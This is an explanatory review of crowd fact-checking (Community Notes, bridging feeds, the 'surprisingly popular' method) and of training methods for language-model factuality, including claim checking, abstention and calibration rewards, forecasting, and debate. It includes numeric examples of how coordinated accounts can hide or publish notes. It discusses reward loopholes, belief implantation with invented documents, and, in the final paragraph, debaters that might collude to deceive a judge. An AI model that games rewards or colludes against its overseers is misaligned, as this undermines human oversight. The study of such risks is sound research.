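In its *Community Notes* opinion, the Oversight Board concludes that notes could improve online discussion if the program has enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation. But the Board has "serious doubts" about how well notes can address harmful misinformation, because they arrive late, few appear, and contributors need reliable outside sources. Notes on Meta's platforms also have weaker consequences than the fact-checks they replaced, since a fact-checker's rating can reduce a post's distribution, while a note only adds context.

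The Oversight Board also questions whether one scale can describe a society's divisions. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X uses a single number for each rater's viewpoint to avoid overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the ratings. The model learns whichever division best explains the ratings, which may not be the one that matters. An expert the Board consulted gave the example of a country with a strong liberal–conservative divide, where raters might still split mainly over memes or a soccer star. A note could then win support from both sides of the soccer split even if almost all the raters were liberals. In countries divided by ethnicity, religion and language at once, a majority could agree on a note that misleads people about a minority.

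The Board recommended keeping the program out of countries in crisis or protracted conflict, and initially out of countries with a history of large disinformation networks. It did not evaluate how well Meta's notes work in the United States. Meta gave it some figures in confidence, and the Board relied mostly on research about X. Meta says in its *Community Notes PAO*, a response updated in June 2026, that it is implementing the recommendation in part. It promises to keep the Board informed about the criteria it considers, but leaves the format and content of those reports for later discussion.

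### What coordinated raters can do

To publish a false note, a campaign needs accounts that the model places on both sides, and building convincing rating histories takes time. Hiding a true note is easier because the campaign needs to spoil the agreement on only one side.

In the simplified example, suppose two raters on each side have found a note helpful, which gives it an intercept of 0.7. Four campaign accounts on side B can hide the note by rating it 0, which lowers side B's average to 1/3 and the intercept to 0.37, just below the threshold. The campaign would need ten accounts, for example five on each side, to publish a false note that all four honest raters had rejected.

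The Columbia Journalism Review describes an apparent attempt to hide a note. An account called Shadow of Ezra had posted an unsupported claim that Jacqueline Kennedy sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin shots. A note refuting the claim gained helpful status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and it lost its status about a day later. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it, since ordinary ratings that arrive later can also change a note's status.

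According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), X has added defenses to the basic model, including detecting groups of accounts that rate together, predicting whether a note's status will flip, and holding back provisionally helpful notes to collect more ratings. Holding notes back makes a brief campaign less effective, but it also delays accurate notes.

### Cross-group agreement as a way to rank feeds

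Platforms could also use agreement between groups to rank ordinary posts. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) tested this in an experiment with about 1,500 Americans. The figures below come from the paper's 2024 version, which reached the same main conclusions.

First, 497 participants voted on 72 short posts about six topics. They could upvote a post, downvote it or pass. They upvoted 57% of posts that agreed with their views and 24% of those that did not. Another 995 participants then stated their beliefs about each topic, saw three posts on it and stated their beliefs again. The researchers had randomly assigned each participant to one of five ways of choosing the posts:

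| Method | Posts each participant saw |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Plain engagement | Those with the most upvotes and downvotes combined |
| Personalized engagement | Those with the most upvotes from the participant's own political side |
| Bridging | Those whose upvotes were most evenly balanced between liberals and conservatives |
| "Intelligence-based" | Those with the most upvotes from the other side and passes from the participant's own side |

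The intelligence-based method is meant to show people facts that their own side overlooks. Three topics had answers that nobody knew at the time, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. For these, Burton and colleagues measured accuracy by the squared distance between people's beliefs and the eventual outcome. For the other three, which were matters of opinion, they measured whether beliefs moved closer together.

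They repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each condition and calculated how often one condition's group did better than another's. A result of 50% means no difference.

| Compared with | Bridging: greater gain in consensus | Intelligence-based: greater gain in the accuracy of the group's average belief | Intelligence-based: greater gain in individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
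| Plain engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| The other new method | 33% | 57% | 59% |

Personalized engagement did worst overall on both consensus and accuracy, although participants gave its posts the most upvotes and rated them the most insightful. This is direct experimental evidence that people can approve of a feed that makes their beliefs less accurate.

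The new methods performed less well than the publicity suggests. Bridging produced more consensus than personalized engagement but less than random posts. The intelligence-based method produced clearly lower accuracy than plain engagement. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, Burton says the method improved accuracy compared with "both random and engagement-based ranking", but the engagement comparison holds only for personalized engagement. The paper claims "partial support" for both methods, which required each to beat only one of the four alternatives.

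This result is also too limited to show that plain engagement improves accuracy. There were only three factual questions with 12 posts on each, so one persuasive post that happened to favor the correct answer could have decided the result. Burton and colleagues found that the effects differed greatly between topics.

The experiment also tested a weak version of bridging, because it ranked posts only by the balance of upvotes between liberals and conservatives. A post with five upvotes from each side would rank above one with 100 from liberals and 80 from conservatives. Community Notes requires high ratings from both sides, so the poor result for consensus may not apply to it.

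Both methods could be manipulated. Under this version of bridging, a few accounts posing as members of the other side could make a post's upvotes look evenly split between the sides. The intelligence-based method is more obviously vulnerable. It shows each side what the other side upvotes most, so an organized group could choose what its opponents read.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Cross-group agreement cannot correct a misconception that most people on both sides hold, even when a minority knows better. Prelec and colleagues' method tries to find the minority's answer by picking the one that gets more votes than voters predicted. This should work because people who know about a common mistake expect many others to make it, while people who make the mistake often don't realize there is an alternative.

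The method solves the two constructed questions about state capitals, which had identical votes and confidence but opposite answers. The predictions below follow from the same assumptions by Bayes' rule:

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Share of "yes" votes that "yes" voters predict | 86% | 50% |
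| Share of "yes" votes that "no" voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Answer that is more popular than predicted | No | Yes |

The method gives the right answer to both questions, whereas a majority vote gets the one about Philadelphia wrong. A platform could use it on claims that sound right to most people, but would have to ask each rater a second, less natural question. It would not help if nobody knew the truth, because there would be no informed minority. It also assumes that people answer honestly and make sensible predictions, but a partisan may have a poor idea of what the other side believes.

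The predictions give dishonest raters a second way to influence the result. Suppose 300 honest people answer the Philadelphia question, and a campaign wants the method to choose "yes". If its members vote "yes" and predict that 81% of people will too, as the average honest rater does, the campaign needs 226 accounts. If they vote "yes" but predict that nobody else will, they lower the average prediction, and 43 accounts are enough. Using the median prediction instead of the average raises that number to 101, since a few extreme predictions barely move a median. Choosing raters at random would make it harder for the campaign to get that many accounts into the same vote.

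## Trials of training methods: source labels, evidence checks and rewards for accuracy

Crowd ratings and notes apply to posts that are already published. Developers can also change how a language model is trained, by labeling training text with its source or by rewarding accurate answers instead of popular ones. Each of these methods relies on some source of information about what is true, and errors in that source can pass into the model. Most of the trials so far use small open models.

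### Labeling the source of each document

Web text in a training corpus usually doesn't include its web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They included the names for the first 90% of pretraining and omitted them for the last 10%, because a model that has always seen the names does badly without them.

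A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests after training on 160 billion tokens of text with source labels, compared with 55.7% without labels. Training without labels took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so labeling reduced the text needed by a third. On TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests, labeling raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. This is weak evidence that the model became more truthful, because Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, a score on 817 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the model trained on 240 billion unlabeled tokens scored 37.8%.

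When the researchers replaced every domain name with a random string, the average score was still 56.7%, so the labels helped by grouping documents from the same site rather than by identifying which sites were accurate. As the theory suggests, telling sources apart helps a model predict text but does not by itself make it favor the truth.

Labels let a developer choose which source the model imitates. The labeled model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when each question was preceded by the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it was preceded by the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. But the developer has to know which sites deserve imitation, and the model imitates a good site's mistakes as well as its facts. Broad categories may not be enough, since *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only detailed labels in front of the text sped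 up learning.

A model can also learn from experience which labels to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about them, such as one revealing that "xyz" was a queen. Separate statements linked each alias to a name. One random tag marked statements that gave the right name, such as Cleopatra for "xyz", and another marked statements that gave a wrong one.

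The researchers then trained the model on correct statements about new aliases, this time without questions and answers. The model later answered questions about an alias better when the statement had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small, and the data were artificial. When asked directly for the person's name, the model did even better if the statement had carried a tag it had never seen before, and this result remains unexplained.

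In this experiment, the questions and answers were the source of truth, and the model learned how reliable each tag was from how often its statements agreed with them. But a tag's good record could outweigh them. When 95% of the reliable tag's statements were true, the model absorbed its occasional false statements more than the other tag's occasional true ones, even though the questions and answers contradicted the false statements. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that models could also treat common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories as reliable, because so much other text seems to support them.

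### Warnings, filters and later corrections

Marking a document as false does not reliably stop a model from believing it. In *Believe It or Not*, some of the invented documents began with a notice that someone had inserted them to make the model believe something false. The notice weakened the resulting beliefs only for egregious claims. The models could recognize the warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, but training on the text still changed what they treated as true. They avoided the belief only when they were also instructed during training to pretend that the information was true.

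Filtering out false text avoids this problem if the filter can recognize which text is false. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared two filters for the claims in fine-tuning text. One kept those that external documents supported, and the other kept those that a truth probe classified as true. Models trained on the probe's selection were more factual. This may be because training on unfamiliar claims, even true ones, teaches a model to state things it hasn't learned. However, this filter would probably keep any misconception that the model learned in pretraining.

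The damage is also hard to undo. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents and then corrected them with truthful ones. The models again answered a direct question correctly, but they did not go back to making the right decisions in a game that depended on the same fact. A developer who tested only the direct question would wrongly conclude that the correction had worked.

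### Checking an answer claim by claim

Developers can also check what a model writes. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used an automated procedure called VeriScore. A language model splits an answer into separate claims, a search engine finds web pages about each claim, and a language model judges whether the pages support it.

Suppose a chatbot writes, "The Great Wall is a World Heritage Site in northern China. Most of what survives dates from the Ming dynasty. You can see it from the Moon." The check might go as follows:

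| Claim | Page found | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The wall is a World Heritage Site | UNESCO's list | Supported |
| It is in northern China | An encyclopedia | Supported |
| Most of what survives is from the Ming dynasty | A history site | Supported |
| You can see it from the Moon | A NASA page that denies it | Not supported |

Three of the four claims have support, so the answer's precision is 75%. For training, Chen and colleagues use a slightly different score:

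score = supported claims / (all claims + 1)

This gives 3/5, or 0.60. Without the last sentence, the answer would score 3/4, or 0.75, so training would teach the model to leave the myth out. But if the search had found only travel blogs that repeat the myth, all four claims would count as supported and the answer would score 4/5, or 0.80, more than it would score without the myth. Training can therefore teach the model a popular error that appears in the search results, even if the developer has removed it from the training text.

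Telling the checker which sources to distrust may not be enough. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable source and told them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. When the reliable source was Reuters, the unreliable source still influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions with a tip from a "predictor". Both moved toward the predictor's answer even when told the predictor was right 0% of the time, which should have led them to rule that answer out. People also disagree about which sources are reliable, which is one reason *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) argues that source ratings should not decide verdicts.

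### Rewards for supported claims

Chen and colleagues used these scores to train Llama 3.1 8B. On average across six tests, the share of claims that were supported rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Unsupported claims per answer fell from 22.1 to 10.8 while supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0, so the model did not become more accurate just by making fewer claims.

Rewarding precision alone was not enough. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A model trained on the precision score alone reached 69.7% precision, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 0.1 whenever a language model preferred the new answer to the original model's, which brought a small approval signal back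 into the reward. The bonus raised the preference rate to 54.4% and lowered precision only slightly, to the 68.1% reported above.

A stricter reward caused a clear loss of detail. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had adapted for reasoning. An answer earned 1 point if every sentence in it had support and 0 otherwise. They also made a checklist of the points a good answer to each question should cover.

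| Model and reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage (0 to 1) | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Qwen, support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Qwen, checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Qwen, mixed reward | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| Llama, before training | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Llama, support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
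| Llama, checklist only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |
| Llama, mixed reward | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

Shorter answers alone could explain much of Llama's gain under the support-only reward. If each sentence independently has a 90% chance of being right, a 19-sentence answer has a 14% chance of containing no errors, and a 9-sentence answer has a 39% chance. The mixed reward gave half its weight to full support, 40% to the checklist and 10% to whether a language model preferred the answer. It improved both support and coverage, but by less than the best single-purpose rewards did. On one set of questions that the models had to answer from memory, almost every answer contained at least one unsupported sentence under every reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to facts the models had never learned.

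Language models did the scoring in both studies. Chen and colleagues did not have people check their results, because an earlier estimate put the cost of checking a single long answer at about $4. They used different models to check answers in training and in the final test, which makes it less likely that the trained model merely exploited one checker's quirks. But both checkers split answers into claims and looked for support on the web, so a myth that is common online could pass both. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids live searches by basing the reward on facts the original model already knew and the researchers had verified. This is cheaper, but it helps little with facts the model never learned.

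### Making a wrong answer cost more than no answer

If a question has a short, settled answer, the developer can compare the model's reply with an answer key. Usually, a correct answer gets 1 point and anything else gets 0. Kalai and colleagues argue that this encourages guessing, much as in school exams. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" gets 0.

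Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining still scores 0. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − c(1 − p)

points from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c), so the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if c is 1, 75% if c is 3, and 90% if c is 9.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, set c to 1. Their training method generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If abstentions and wrong answers both score −1, a group that contains only these two gives the model no reason to prefer abstaining. Scoring abstentions at 0 gives it one. The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt:

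| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| +1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| +1 if correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by about two-thirds, but the model then declined to answer more than a third of the questions and gave fewer correct answers than the model that always guessed. The paper's best-known figure, a drop in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from one of the four sets, where correct answers also rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% on average and correct answers fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%, so the improvement came from declining more questions.

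This method depends on the answer key being correct. If the key contains a popular misconception, a model loses a point for giving the correct answer, and training makes it more likely to repeat the error or decline to answer.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Abstaining also hides useful information, since someone might want an answer that is 45% likely to be right as long as they know the odds. A developer can instead train the model to state its confidence and score that with the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950:

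penalty = (q − a)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if correct | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The average penalty is lowest when the model's stated confidence matches its true chance of being correct, whether that is 70% or any other probability. If p is the true chance and q is the stated confidence, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p.

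With this penalty alone, a model could avoid losing points by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) closes this loophole by adding a point for a correct answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states that probability, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². An answer that is 70% likely to be right earns 0.49 on average, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0.

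The logarithmic score would not work here, because the deliberately wrong answer would earn more than an answer that is 50% likely to be right. This rule subtracts the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the 50% answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. The model got 62.1% right, about the same as the 63.0% for a version rewarded only for correctness. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for the other version. This calibration carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 for the version rewarded only for correctness and 40 for the original model.

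The model learns to estimate how likely its answer is to match the answer key. If the key contains a misconception that the model can predict, the model scores best by stating that misconception with high confidence.

### Forecasts that later resolve

Questions about the future avoid many problems with answer keys, because nobody knows the answer when writing the question. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a model on 100,000 past yes-or-no questions, 90,000 of them synthetic, along with news articles from before each question's prediction date. The best system combined seven training runs and had a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

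When a model is trained on past events, the answers may have leaked into its training text or search results. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) lists leaks through online search as a known pitfall. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), the model does its own searches, with filters meant to block anything published after a question's cutoff date. The researchers trained it on over 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a betting site. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and it learned to search less. On 265 questions, it effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model from 2025, scoring 0.254 to Opus's 0.256 at about 5% of the cost.

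Testing on events that have not happened yet is safer. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), training finished by August 25, 2026, and the test questions came from betting markets that opened on or after August 31.

A single outcome is noisy evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 90% will score better than one who says 70% whenever it happens, which is 70% of the time. The accurate forecaster scores better only on average, so training needs many questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses the logarithmic score but keeps forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the penalty for one confident wrong forecast to 6.9.

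Useful training questions also have to resolve soon. The questions the Belief-State researchers wrote themselves resolved within three to seven days, which suits prices and sports results. A claim about diet and heart disease might take decades to resolve, and the myth about the Great Wall will never resolve as a forecast. Someone has to declare the outcome, often from news reports, and a mistaken ruling rewards the wrong forecast.

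### Debate between models

Debate is a proposed method for questions that no answer key, reliable source or future outcome can settle. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may know less than either of them reads the transcript and chooses. The idea is that a judge who would not notice a flaw alone may recognize it when the opponent points it out. The judge's decisions can then serve as rewards in training.

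*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports what judges believed before and after the debate. Without the first measurement, a judge who already knew the answer would make debate look effective. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debates and 57.6% after them, a gain that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.028). The paper says the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that comparison provides no statistical support for the claim (p = 1.0).

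Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

Even after the debates, the human judges were wrong 42% of the time. If a developer used such verdicts as rewards, the model could learn to predict the judges' shared mistakes, as it can with any raters.

Debate seems safer than listening to one adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B as judges of claims about COVID-19 and climate change. A single adviser made them more accurate when it argued for the right answer and much less accurate when it argued confidently for the wrong one. The judges were harder to mislead when they heard two opposing debaters, although GPT-4o's accuracy depended on who spoke first and how capable the debaters were.

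It is less clear whether debate would work for models far more capable than their judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other contests between an overseer and a stronger model. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but rates fell in all four contests as the stronger model improved. The comparison also assumed that the debaters were trying to defeat each other. Advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge and not point out each other's errors.
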